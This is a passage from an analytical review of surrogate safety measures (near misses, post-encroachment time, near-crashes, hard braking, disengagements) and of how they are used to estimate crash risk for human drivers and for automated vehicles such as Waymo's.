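Much of the later work has tried to make the curve fitting less arbitrary. Yue and colleagues estimated the threshold from the data along with the model's other parameters. They fitted one distribution to ordinary conflicts and a generalized Pareto distribution to extreme ones, and let the threshold between them vary with traffic conditions. They tried five distributions for the ordinary conflicts, using data from three intersections with traffic signals in Surrey, British Columbia. A lognormal distribution gave the most accurate crash estimates, and these were also more accurate than estimates using thresholds chosen from plots or by the older statistical method. But with only three intersections, one of the five distributions could easily have come out ahead by luck, and a test at new intersections would be more convincing.

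In Leeds, pooling the simulation runs cut one site's crash estimate almost to zero. A modest difference in the shape of the fitted distribution could change the estimate by that much.

Some recent studies estimate risk over seconds instead of crashes over years. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, used recordings from sensor-equipped cars at 28 sites along Biscayne Boulevard in Miami. They chose block maxima because peaks over threshold is sensitive to the choice of threshold and needs extra steps to handle strings of related measurements. They define crash risk as the probability that TTC falls below a critical value. They report scores of 0.75 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of risky cases above safe ones. This kind of score measures only the ranking, so a model whose probabilities were all ten times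 too high would score just as well. The result therefore doesn't show that the method can estimate a number of crashes.

Two studies of left turns across oncoming traffic tested PET more directly by comparing it with crash history. *Evaluation of postencroachment time as surrogate for opposing left-turn crashes* (2013) measured PETs from video of four-way intersections with signals and found that the correlation with crashes depended heavily on the threshold. The best results came from a threshold as low as 1 second. That fits the results from Bellevue, where rear-end crashes were more closely related to extreme conflicts than to all conflicts.

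*Can post encroachment time substitute intersection characteristics in crash prediction models?* (2018) found that PET and traffic volume together predicted left-turn crashes better than PET alone. Adding sight distance, slope and other intersection features barely improved the predictions, possibly because those features had already affected drivers' PETs. If so, PET can show the effect of a blocked sightline, which the simulated drivers in British Columbia would have ignored.

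A threshold that works for cars may not suit other road users. In Taiwan, Lin, Su and Hu (2024) used peaks over threshold to assess separate PET thresholds for different pairs of vehicles. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) points out that a PET of 2 seconds may be dangerous for cars crossing at an intersection but is not unusual for cyclists. A single curve fitted to all road users would mix dangerous events with ordinary ones, as happened with the queues at site 97903.

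### Whether crashes belong on the same curve

Extreme value theory can estimate crashes from near misses only if both follow the same distribution. The theory assumes that the extremes come from a single process. If crashes come from a different one, a curve can fit the near misses perfectly and still be wrong about crashes. Checking the fit won't reveal the problem, because the curve is fitted only to near misses.

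Tarko (2018) argues in *Estimating the expected number of crashes with traffic conflicts* that the assumption holds only for conflicts close enough to a crash. When two vehicles cross 5 seconds apart, the gap depends mostly on the signal timing and how quickly people like to set off. Hardly anyone means to cross half a second behind another car, so when the gap is that short, something has probably gone wrong, as it has in a crash. On this view, the Indiana curves included too much ordinary driving because they used PETs of several seconds.

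A stricter threshold leaves fewer conflicts to fit. In the worked example, lowering the threshold from 2 seconds to 1 second would remove about 90% of the conflicts, so collecting the same number would take roughly ten times as long.

A more basic objection is that in many crashes nobody took evasive action. Near misses mostly involve people who noticed the danger and reacted. If crashes mostly involve people who never noticed, we may learn little about how often inattentive drivers collide from how well attentive drivers avoid each other. Davis and colleagues' causal model allows for this possibility.

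Tarko's reply defines a conflict by the failure that caused it. *Identification of Failure-Caused Traffic Conflicts in Tracking Systems* explains that such a conflict is an event that would end in a crash if nobody responded in time. The driver is at first unaware of the hazard, and the time taken to respond varies. Most drivers respond quickly, some respond late and have a near miss, and a few would have responded only after the moment of impact. The response times of drivers who crashed without braking therefore belong to the same distribution as those of drivers who braked at the last moment.

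Tarko shows that these delays follow a Lomax distribution, a generalized Pareto distribution with a positive shape parameter, under certain assumptions. One way to get this result is to assume that each driver has a constant chance of noticing the hazard from one moment to the next, and that this chance varies between drivers according to a gamma distribution. The drivers still unaware after a long delay are then mostly the inattentive ones, so the probability of even longer delays falls slowly and never reaches zero.

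In Indiana, 11 of the 12 fitted shape parameters were negative. The curves were fitted to PETs, not response delays, so they don't directly contradict Tarko's theory. But when the shape parameter is negative, the estimated chance of a crash can be zero, which can't happen when it is positive, and the estimate was zero at some sites that had already had several crashes.

The reply answers the objection for drivers who are slow to notice, provided that very slow drivers are an extension of moderately slow ones. It is less persuasive for a driver who has fallen asleep, or who runs a red light long after it changed. Suppose the intersection in the worked example has a shape of −0.2, which gives 0.3 expected crashes a year from its 1,000 conflicts. Suppose also that twice a year a sleeping driver crosses another car's path, hitting it once and missing it once by luck. True crashes would then average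 1.3 a year, over four times the estimate, but the sleeping drivers would add only one near miss to the 1,000 used to fit the curve. An engineer would need crash records or crash investigations to discover the crashes caused by sleeping drivers.

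## Near-crashes and hard braking recorded inside vehicles

A camera inside a car can show whether the driver was asleep, which a camera above an intersection can't, and it also records crashes that nobody reports to the police. In the early 2000s, researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study. They fitted 100 cars in and around Washington, D.C., with cameras, radar and motion sensors, and people drove them as usual for about a year. The study covered 241 drivers, because friends and relatives sometimes borrowed the cars.

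*Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) describes how the team found crashes and near-crashes. Nobody could watch all the video, so software flagged braking at 0.6 g or more (about 5.9 m/s²), braking at 0.4 g or more with a time-to-collision (TTC) of 4 seconds or less, and several other patterns. Drivers could also flag a moment by pressing a button. Staff watched 90 seconds of video around each of more than 110,000 flagged moments and discarded most of them as false alarms. A crash was any contact, however slight, that measurably transferred energy. A near-crash was an event in which somebody avoided a crash by a rapid evasive manoeuvre close to the vehicle's limits.

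The study recorded 69 crashes with complete data and 761 near-crashes. More than half of the crashes (36) were light bumps or tyres hitting a kerb. Only 12 appeared in police reports, and five of those involved an injury or an inflated airbag.

A larger successor, the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP2), recorded about 3,500 drivers between 2010 and 2013. Research In Action's *Why Studying Near Crashes Matters* describes an analysis of 4,818 near-crashes from SHRP2. The program's definition of a crash was even broader and included any unplanned departure from the road, even by a single tyre (McClafferty and Walker, 2024, *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*). Coders sorted crashes into four levels, from low-risk tyre strikes to crashes with an injury, an airbag deployment, a rollover or a tow.

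Each of the two studies recorded its crashes and near-crashes in the same cars over the same months, whereas the Kansas City team had to compare four days of conflicts with crashes from three earlier years.

### Two conditions for using near-crashes

Guo and colleagues asked whether researchers could add near-crashes to crashes when estimating how dangerous an activity such as dialling a phone is. Their two conditions were that near-crashes and crashes should have the same or similar causes, and that their frequencies should be strongly related in different settings.

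The second condition comes from the arithmetic of the odds ratio, which compares how common a factor is in crashes with how common it is in ordinary driving. Let A be the crashes with a distracted driver and B the crashes without one, and let C and D be the corresponding numbers of randomly chosen clips of ordinary driving. Then

odds ratio = (A × D) ÷ (B × C)

If there are k near-crashes for every crash, whether or not the driver is distracted, adding near-crashes to the crash counts multiplies both A and B by (1 + k). The odds ratio stays the same, and its margin of error shrinks because there are more events.

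Guo and colleagues give an invented example with 15 crashes, 10 of them involving a distracted driver, and 150 clips of ordinary driving, 50 of them involving a distracted driver. The odds ratio for distraction is 4, with a 95 percent interval from 1.35 to 11.79. Adding 45 near-crashes with the same share of distracted drivers as the crashes leaves the odds ratio at 4 and narrows the interval to 2.13 to 7.52. But if only 15 of those 45 near-crashes involved distraction, the odds ratio would fall to 1.43 and no longer be statistically significant, which would hide a real danger.

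The evidence on the first condition was indirect. Crashes and near-crashes had almost the same number of contributing factors, such as distraction or poor light (2.04 and 2.14 on average), and no factor appeared only in crashes. The clearest difference was in how drivers responded. The driver of the instrumented car did not react in 34 percent of crashes, compared with 5 percent of near-crashes. When the danger was a vehicle ahead, drivers failed to react in 9 of 14 crashes and in none of the 377 near-crashes.

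Guo and colleagues argue that this does not violate the first condition, because they count only the factors that create the danger as causes. The driver's last response then determines whether the event is a crash or a near-crash. But a near-crash by definition involves an evasive manoeuvre, so the data could never include a near-crash in which nobody reacted. The causal model of Davis and colleagues implies that anything that makes drivers more likely to fail to react, such as drowsiness, will look less dangerous in near-crashes than it is.

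Across six kinds of weather, the number of near-crashes accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the number of crashes. That figure mostly reflects how much people drove in each kind of weather. They did most of their driving in clear weather, so most crashes and near-crashes happened then.

The ratio of crashes to near-crashes was less stable. There was one crash for every 13 near-crashes on dry roads and one for every 7.5 on wet roads. On snow, there were four of each. For conflicts with a vehicle ahead, the figures were one in 42 on dry roads and one in 7 on all other surfaces.

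Near-crashes helped identify drivers who crashed. Each additional near-crash was associated with a 23 percent increase in a driver's expected number of crashes. But the formula did not include distance driven, so part of this association may exist because some people drove more.

### How near-crashes change the estimated risks

Guo and colleagues calculated odds ratios for five factors, first from the 69 crashes alone and then with the near-crashes added. "Complex distraction" means tasks such as dialling or reading.

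| Factor | Crashes only (95% interval) | Crashes and near-crashes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 7.12 (3.94 to 12.87) | 4.32 (3.48 to 5.36) |
| Complex distraction | 5.58 (2.23 to 13.98) | 4.29 (3.11 to 5.91) |
| Road not dry | 3.11 (1.81 to 5.33) | 1.56 (1.28 to 1.90) |
| Bad weather | 1.79 (0.89 to 3.63) | 1.12 (0.87 to 1.44) |
| Not daylight | 1.40 (0.86 to 2.28) | 1.21 (1.04 to 1.40) |

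Including near-crashes lowered every estimate and narrowed every interval. Guo and colleagues conclude that the combined figure is a lower bound, so a factor that looks dangerous in the combined data is at least that dangerous when only crashes are counted.

This is useful if it holds generally, but there is little evidence that it does. Road surface is the only factor for which the gap between crashes and near-crashes is clearly larger than chance would produce. Bad weather and wet roads also tend to occur together, so the five factors amount to fewer than five independent checks.

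The direction of the bias depends on how a factor changes the ratio of near-crashes to crashes, and traffic density, which is not in the table, changes it the other way. There were 41 crashes and 244 near-crashes in free-flowing traffic, and 7 crashes and 191 near-crashes in denser but stable traffic. Compared with free flow, the denser traffic therefore looks 4.6 times as dangerous when judged by near-crashes as by crashes, however many miles people drove in each. Dense traffic often brings cars close together, but drivers may be paying attention. For a factor like this, the near-crash estimate is too high, so it is not a lower bound.

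### Knipling's objection

Ronald Knipling, an American truck-safety consultant, thinks the whole approach is unsound for most purposes. In *Naturalistic Driving Events* (2015), he points out that a crash is defined by its consequences, while researchers define near-crashes and milder events by manoeuvres and choose the thresholds themselves. If they lower the threshold for swerving, the mix of events contains more swerves, and nothing ensures that this mix matches the crashes that hurt people.

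Knipling and af Wåhlberg argue in *The Heterogeneity Principle* that the causes of crashes differ by type and by severity. They cite estimates that drivers were drowsy in 3 percent of crashes without injury, 8 percent of injury crashes and 15 percent of fatal ones. Their argument disputes an old idea from factory safety. H. W. Heinrich, an American engineer, pictured accidents as a triangle with 300 unsafe acts at the base, 29 minor injuries above them and one major injury at the top, all with the same causes. The 22 percent of American crashes that injure or kill someone also account for 91 percent of the total harm.

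Fatigue is Knipling's best example, because government-funded studies had used these events to judge how long truck drivers may safely work. In a set of 915 events recorded in trucks, only one driver was asleep (about 0.1 percent), compared with 3.8 percent in a national investigation of serious truck crashes. In another set of 3,270 truck events, the risk of an event was 1.9 times as high when drivers seemed less tired. A regulator who relied on those counts might conclude that fatigue makes trucks safer. In a 2015 opinion piece for the trucking newspaper Transport Topics, Knipling complained that Congress had still ordered another study of the same kind.

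That reversal did not appear in the 100-Car data, where drowsiness raised the odds of a near-crash about fourfold even with the crashes left out. The car and truck studies used different triggers and different drivers, which tends to support Knipling's point that results depend on how researchers build the dataset.

Knipling also used Guo's tables. If near-crashes represent crashes, they should be of similar types in similar proportions. Across 14 types of conflict, such as a vehicle ahead or a vehicle in the next lane, the counts of crashes and near-crashes had a correlation of only 0.44. Single-vehicle events, including collisions with objects and parked cars, made up 54 percent of crashes and 8 percent of near-crashes. Knipling reasoned that if near-crashes differ this much from minor crashes, they must differ even more from serious ones.

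The same tables suggest that near-crashes may be closer in type to harmful crashes than to minor contacts. Most of the single-vehicle crashes were tyre strikes and other light contacts. When the comparison is limited to the 12 police-reported crashes, the correlation with near-crashes rises to about 0.67. Eight of those 12 were rear-end crashes, as were most of the near-crashes. Twelve is a very small sample, but SHRP2 has the same pattern, with rear-end collisions making up 54 percent of its 98 most severe crashes and only 12 percent of its 597 minor contacts.

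Near-crashes and crashes of the same type don't necessarily have the same causes. In *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson used extreme value theory to check whether near-crashes in which the instrumented car almost hit the one ahead form a continuum with crashes of the same kind, and found a "severe discrepancy" between them. Jonasson concluded that the crashes themselves had little relevance for traffic safety. Most were too minor for the police to hear about, so they were a poor standard for judging near-crashes.

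Virginia Tech has responded by grading near-crashes by severity. This is hard because there is no damage to measure and a frightened driver may brake much harder than necessary. McClafferty and Walker wrote a four-level scale based on relative speed, TTC and the type of conflict, and found that raters agreed more often when they had training and reference sheets. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) then applied such ratings to 2,000 SHRP2 near-crashes and compared them with crashes and ordinary driving. It supports using near-crashes to study high-severity and moderate-severity events, but calls for more work on their validity for extreme crashes, which are the ones Knipling was worried about.

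Some researchers treat near-crashes as the standard for testing other measures. Lu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data*, compared time-to-collision (TTC) with five other measures on 85 rear-end events from the 100-Car study, 84 of which were near-crashes. They classed events as high-risk by how the driver braked, then set each measure's threshold to capture all of those events. Because braking defined the high-risk events, the comparison can show which measure best identifies hard braking but not which best predicts crashes.

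Knipling still accepts that hard braking may be a reasonable model for forward collisions in traffic. He asks researchers to first name the crashes they care about, then choose and weight events until their profile matches those crashes, and check the match on several characteristics.

*Statistical Analysis*, a chapter in the report of a SHRP2 project, uses crash records to test whether curves raise the rate of drifting out of the lane by the same factor as the rate of crashes in which a car leaves the road. On rural roads with medium-width shoulders, the two factors differed by a factor of about 1.5 (95 percent interval roughly 1.2 to 1.8). The researchers concluded that drifting was a poor surrogate for these crashes, even though both happened more often on curves.

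### A multiplier for each type of crash

Weighting matters most when someone adds up different types of event. In *Challenges and Recommendations Using Surrogates for Safety Impact Assessment*, Bärgman, Zhao and Flannagan (2025) calculated the number of near-crashes in SHRP2 for each severe crash. They found about 16 when a vehicle turned across another's path and 115 when a driver nearly hit the vehicle ahead. They call these numbers multipliers. Each is the inverse of a crash-to-conflict ratio, and those ratios had varied just as widely by type in Kansas City.

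The 100-Car counts are roughly consistent with them. There were 95 near-crashes per police-reported crash for conflicts with a vehicle ahead and 13.5 for turns across oncoming traffic, though these ratios are based on only four and two police-reported crashes, respectively.

Suppose a group of cars has 1,150 rear-end near-crashes and 160 turning near-crashes in a year. The multipliers imply ten severe crashes of each type. A new safety system prevents 80 percent of both mild and severe rear-end events but doesn't prevent any turning events.

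| Type | Near-crashes before | Near-crashes after | Severe crashes before | Severe crashes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 1,150 | 230 | 10 | 2 |
| Turning | 160 | 160 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,310 | 390 | 20 | 12 |

Near-crashes fall by 70 percent and severe crashes by 40 percent. A second system that prevented 80 percent of the turning events and no rear-end events would also cut severe crashes by 40 percent, but near-crashes would fall by only 10 percent. Anyone who compared the two systems by total near-crashes would think the first was seven times as good. The remedy is to divide each type's near-crashes by its own multiplier before adding them up:

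severe crashes = (rear-end near-crashes ÷ 115) + (turning near-crashes ÷ 16)

The correction requires enough severe crashes to estimate the multipliers. A multiplier based on ten severe crashes has a relative error of about 32 percent from chance alone. The correction also assumes that the system prevents the same share of near-crashes as of severe crashes, and Bärgman and colleagues warn that this assumption is often unjustified.

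Near-crashes and severe crashes can even move in opposite directions. Suppose drivers come to trust the first system and stop watching the road. Rear-end near-crashes still fall by 80 percent, from 1,150 to 230, but one severe crash now happens for every 20 near-crashes instead of every 115. Severe crashes of this type would rise from 10 to 11.5, while the old multiplier would give an estimate of two. Bärgman and colleagues wrote with automated driving in mind, but any treatment that changes how drivers respond could have this effect.

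### Hard braking from Android Auto

Cameras and video coders are too expensive to use across a whole road network. Google can count hard braking much more cheaply, because its Android Auto software receives wheel speeds from cars while people use navigation. *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026) defines an event as any deceleration of more than 3 m/s². This threshold is about half the 100-Car study's main braking trigger, and nobody checks video to see what happened.

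Li and colleagues, from Google, Virginia Tech and two business schools, compared hard braking with police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. Eighteen times as many segments had hard braking as had crashes. This wider coverage is the main attraction for a road agency, but it isn't evidence that hard braking is a valid proxy for crashes, since any sufficiently common event would occur on more segments than crashes do.

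To test validity, they fitted a formula for the crash rate that allowed for traffic volume, road type, lanes, ramps and bends. Road segments with more hard braking per mile had significantly more crashes per mile in both states. But the coefficient for braking was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The results section lists the predictor as the logarithm of the braking rate but omits the base. If it is the natural logarithm, as is usual in such formulas, doubling the braking rate multiplies the crash rate by 2 to the power of the coefficient. The effect is smaller if the base is 10.

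| Change in crash rate when braking doubles | Virginia | California |
|---|---|---|
| If the logarithm is natural | +17% | +1.4% |
| If the logarithm is base 10 | +7% | +0.6% |

If the ratio of crashes to hard braking were constant, doubling the braking would double the crashes. The estimated increase is far smaller in both states. Measurement error probably explains some of the gap, because one month of braking on a quiet road is a noisy sample and Google's privacy protection makes the data less precise. Error is a less obvious explanation for why the link is so much weaker in California. Li and colleagues mention differences in traffic, roads and driving habits.

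The study's charts make the relationship between hard braking and crashes look stronger than its coefficients do. The charts divide the segments of each road type into ten groups by braking rate and plot each group's average crash rate, which produces a nearly straight rising line. Each point is an average of a thousand or more segments, so the line doesn't show how much individual segments depart from it, which matters to an agency that has to choose individual segments.

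*Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a paper on crash prediction, argues that surrogate measures can reliably rank dangers but not estimate absolute risk, because their correlation with crashes changes with the setting, the threshold and the study design. The gap between the two states fits the claim about absolute risk. If the effect is as small as California's, braking would also add little to a ranking.

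Arora and Li highlight a freeway merge in the San Francisco Bay Area that had a crash about every six weeks for a decade. Its braking rate was some 70 times the California freeway average, and they write that the braking data successfully flagged it. But the study presents this segment as the California freeway with the highest crash rate, and finding heavy braking at a place already known for crashes is easier than using braking data to locate crashes. By the California coefficient, a 70-fold increase in braking would raise expected crashes by only about 9 percent.

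Another problem is that the braking data came from September 2025 and the crashes from the ten years before. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can pick up only things that stay much the same for years, such as a road's layout. If a city rebuilt a dangerous junction in 2023, the crash count would mostly describe the old junction and the braking count the new one. The result is an association between lasting features of roads, and it doesn't show that a rise in braking this month warns of crashes next year. It also doesn't show that braking and crashes have a common cause, although Arora and Li use the phrase "causally links".

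To test whether hard braking predicts crashes, researchers would need to count braking on new road segments, count the crashes that follow, and compare the braking-based forecast with one based on past crashes and traffic volume. On the merge near San Francisco, it would be hard for braking data to give a more accurate forecast than ten years of crash records. Braking data would be most valuable on roads with few recorded crashes, but its accuracy is also hardest to check there.

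*Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* compared harsh braking and crashes in New Jersey over the same six months of 2024. It found that each additional harsh-braking event on a mile of interstate was associated with about 1 percent more crashes. Because the periods match, some of the braking may be a result of the crashes it is supposed to predict, since drivers brake hard when they reach the queue behind a crash.

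The New Jersey threshold was about 1.8 m/s², little more than half of Google's, so some braking that counts as an event in the New Jersey study would not count in Google's. Even one supplier's counts may not be comparable over time. *Connected Vehicle Trajectory Data to Screen Network...* (2025), a report from Indiana, cites a figure of about 147 hard-braking events per crash in road-work zones, then notes that carmakers and data vendors have changed their thresholds and calculations. A software update could therefore make a state's roads look safer even if driving had not changed.

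### When drivers know the score

The drivers discussed so far had no reason to care how often they braked, but insurers and trucking companies now score drivers on it. Motive, which sells dashboard cameras to trucking companies, expects its customers to rely increasingly on near-collisions and other recorded behaviour instead of crashes and insurance claims, according to the Ontario Trucking Association's *Behaviour Drives Truck Crash Risk*. Motive counts seven near-collisions for every collision. Managers like such measures because they can step in before anyone is hurt.

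Google's results don't support scoring drivers. Arora and Li say their findings apply to road segments and allow no conclusion about how a person drives in general. The 100-Car study's link between a driver's near-crashes and crashes is more relevant to scoring, but those drivers were not trying to lower a score.

A driver who wants fewer hard-braking events can leave a longer gap, which should reduce crashes too. The driver could also brake at 2.9 m/s² instead of 3.1, which improves the score and changes almost nothing else, or avoid braking when it is needed. If a car travelling at 50 km/h is 30 metres from the stop line when the light turns amber, stopping requires braking at 3.2 m/s² or more. That counts as a hard-braking event, but driving through does not, even if the light turns red before the car reaches the line.

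The ratio of crashes to hard braking would change in all these cases unless crashes fell in the same proportion as braking. Knipling and af Wåhlberg cite industrial cases in which a similar ratio changed, because programmes aimed at workers' behaviour reduced minor injuries far more than major ones.

Trials of feedback to drivers have had mixed long-term results even on driving behaviour, and an effect on crashes is much harder to detect. The 100-Car vehicles had about 0.12 police-reported crashes each per year. At that rate, a trial would need roughly 3,000 cars in each of two groups for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in crashes. Near-crashes were over 60 times as common, so detecting the same fall in them would take about 50 cars per group, or several times that many after allowing for differences between drivers. A trial of a few hundred drivers can therefore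 show that feedback improves the score, but not whether it prevents crashes. A large insurer could test that by randomly choosing which customers receive a score and comparing the two groups' claims.

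## Judging cars driven by software

An engineer who rebuilds a junction can eventually check the result against crash records, but a company that replaces the driver with software has to argue that its cars are safe before the public rides in them, when there are hardly any crashes to count. From 2009 to 2015 Google's self-driving cars, the forerunners of Waymo's taxis, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how many miles would be enough to show that such cars are safe.

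### How many miles a death rate takes

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on American roads per 100 million miles driven. Suppose a fleet of automated cars drives n miles without a death. If its true death rate were r per mile, the probability of such a clean record would be e^(−rn). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below r, that probability has to be 5 percent or less:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 ÷ r

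Under the rule of three, cars driven by software would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock worked out the distance for two harder tasks as well, and for milder outcomes than death.

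| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than this, if it has no such events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What its rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is 20% below the human rate (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

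The last row follows from

miles = λ × (2.49 ÷ (h − λ))²

where h is the human rate per mile and λ is the software's. The gap between the two rates is squared, so a much better driver needs far fewer miles. A car that halved the death rate could show it in about 1.1 billion miles instead of 11 billion.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, and recommended adding simulation, tests of particular behaviours and pilot studies. In a companion article, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra noted that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, and called widespread deployment "the true test". Until cars were widely deployed, companies and regulators had to use proxies.

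### Handovers to a human driver

California chose to track disengagements, the moments when the software hands control to the human test driver or the driver takes over. Companies testing in the state reported their disengagements and miles each year, and journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement. In 2019, Waymo drove 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, drove 12,221 (Claims Journal, 2020).

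The rule required a report when a "failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when safety required the driver to take control immediately. Insurance Journal's *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don’t Add Up* (2018) noted that companies had considerable leeway in interpreting this wording. If one company reported every handover and another reported only the 10% it judged necessary for safety, identical software would look ten times better at the second company.

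Companies also chose where to drive. Suppose the same software has a disengagement every 2,000 miles downtown and every 20,000 miles on quiet suburban roads. A company that does 90 percent of its testing in the suburbs would report about 10,500 miles per disengagement, and one that does 90 percent downtown would report about 2,200, though the second company may be learning more. A company can also improve its figure by telling test drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which makes the testing more dangerous.

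The companies disliked the measure. Waymo said that it "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology, according to the law firm Fenwick. In April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that ended the requirement. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, even a routine or precautionary one. That is broader than the wording Insurance Journal had quoted, so the regulator and the companies may never have agreed on what counted as a disengagement.

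California now requires companies to report takeovers only when a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably, a measure the industry proposed. Companies still have to judge which takeovers qualify. The new rules also require them to report hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). California has replaced one proxy with several, including hard braking, which researchers have so far checked mainly on human drivers.

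### Human thresholds for a different kind of driver

The usual cut-offs for time-to-collision (TTC) and hard braking suit human drivers, who typically need about a second to react. If a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stopped vehicle 15 metres ahead, its TTC is 1.5 seconds. A person who takes one second to brake has 5 metres left and crashes, because stopping in that distance would require a deceleration of 10 m/s², more than a dry road allows. Software that brakes after 0.3 seconds has 12 metres left and can stop in time at only 4.2 m/s². A conflict count would treat both encounters equally, so a crash-to-conflict ratio taken from human drivers would predict too many crashes for this software.

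Other failures could push the error the opposite way. If software doesn't recognise an object as an obstacle, it won't brake at all. And if the conflict count comes from the car's own sensors, it will omit any obstacle they missed. Tarko's case for extrapolating from near misses to crashes assumed that human delays range continuously from ordinary to very long. Software might instead respond almost instantly nearly every time and occasionally not at all, and then the near misses would reveal little about the failures. Even for human drivers, *Simulating the Unseen* reports no consensus on which TTC values signify danger, except for very low ones.

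A conflict also involves two drivers, and the ratio depends on which of them has to react. A ratio based on human drivers may still be about right when a person follows a Waymo car too closely, but there is no reason to expect that when the Waymo car is the follower. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that, per mile, Waymo's driverless cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often. A single ratio for all rear-end conflicts would hide this difference.

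*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, so it could include companies that don't publish their mileage. A language model sorted operators' written crash reports into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes that involved a turn across another vehicle's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as serious enough to report. For single-vehicle crashes, the share was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. The single-vehicle result is more reliable because the model tended to put too many crashes in that category, which would overstate the driverless share. Jang could not directly check the model's accuracy on turns.

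The multipliers used to estimate severe crashes from near-crashes of each type came from human drivers. These differences are a reason to doubt that the multipliers apply to software, but they don't prove that they fail to. A type of crash can become rarer because the software gets into fewer conflicts of that kind or because it handles each one better, and only the second changes the ratio of crashes to conflicts. To separate the two, researchers would need data on near-crashes and crashes from the same fleet. Waymo's public data files cover crashes and miles, but not near-crashes.

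### Simulated handovers and reconstructed crashes

Developers can also simulate what would have happened if the test driver had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators at the wheel and combines real collisions with ones simulated after the operator took over. The Waymo car hit a vehicle in front only once, in a simulated collision where the other driver had cut in and immediately braked, apparently out of hostility. The mileage was enough to measure mild collisions and detect moderate or large differences in their frequency, but not to measure severe ones.

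To study severe crashes, Waymo reconstructed fatal collisions between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The first result was easier to get, because software that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights avoids many such crashes by never creating the danger. When it replaces the other driver, the software has to respond to somebody else's mistake.

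Both results can only cover crashes that people have had. If software has crashes that no human driver would have, they aren't in the Chandler records, and a perfect score there doesn't show that the software would avoid them. Artefacts of the simulator also affect the results of simulated tests.

Simulation can still identify a driving system that is much worse than a human. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It passed 6 of 14 tests of basic competence and had about three crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Almost any reasonable measure would detect a deficiency that large. Telling a driver slightly worse than a human from one slightly better is much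 harder, and the Autoware result doesn't show that the tests can do it.

### The crash record so far

Waymo has since driven far enough for direct comparisons with human drivers. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. It compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in similar vehicles, on similar roads in the same places. Crashes between vehicles at intersections with a reported injury were 96 percent less frequent for Waymo (95 percent interval 87 to 99), and intersection crashes that set off an airbag were 91 percent less frequent (76 to 98). Waymo's summary of the study gives reductions of 92 percent for injury crashes with pedestrians and 82 percent each for those with cyclists and motorcyclists. None of the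 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles. Waymo's figures show 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, 82 percent fewer crashes with an airbag deployment and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death. Waymo had about 3 crashes of this last kind, where human drivers would have had 58. The table breaks down the injury crashes, with intervals that account for chance in Waymo's counts but not for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

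| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% | −94 to −98% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% | −36 to −58% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% | −84 to −97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% | −90 to −100% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% | −69 to −91% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% | −74 to −94% |
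| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% | −37 to −73% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% | −63 to −92% |

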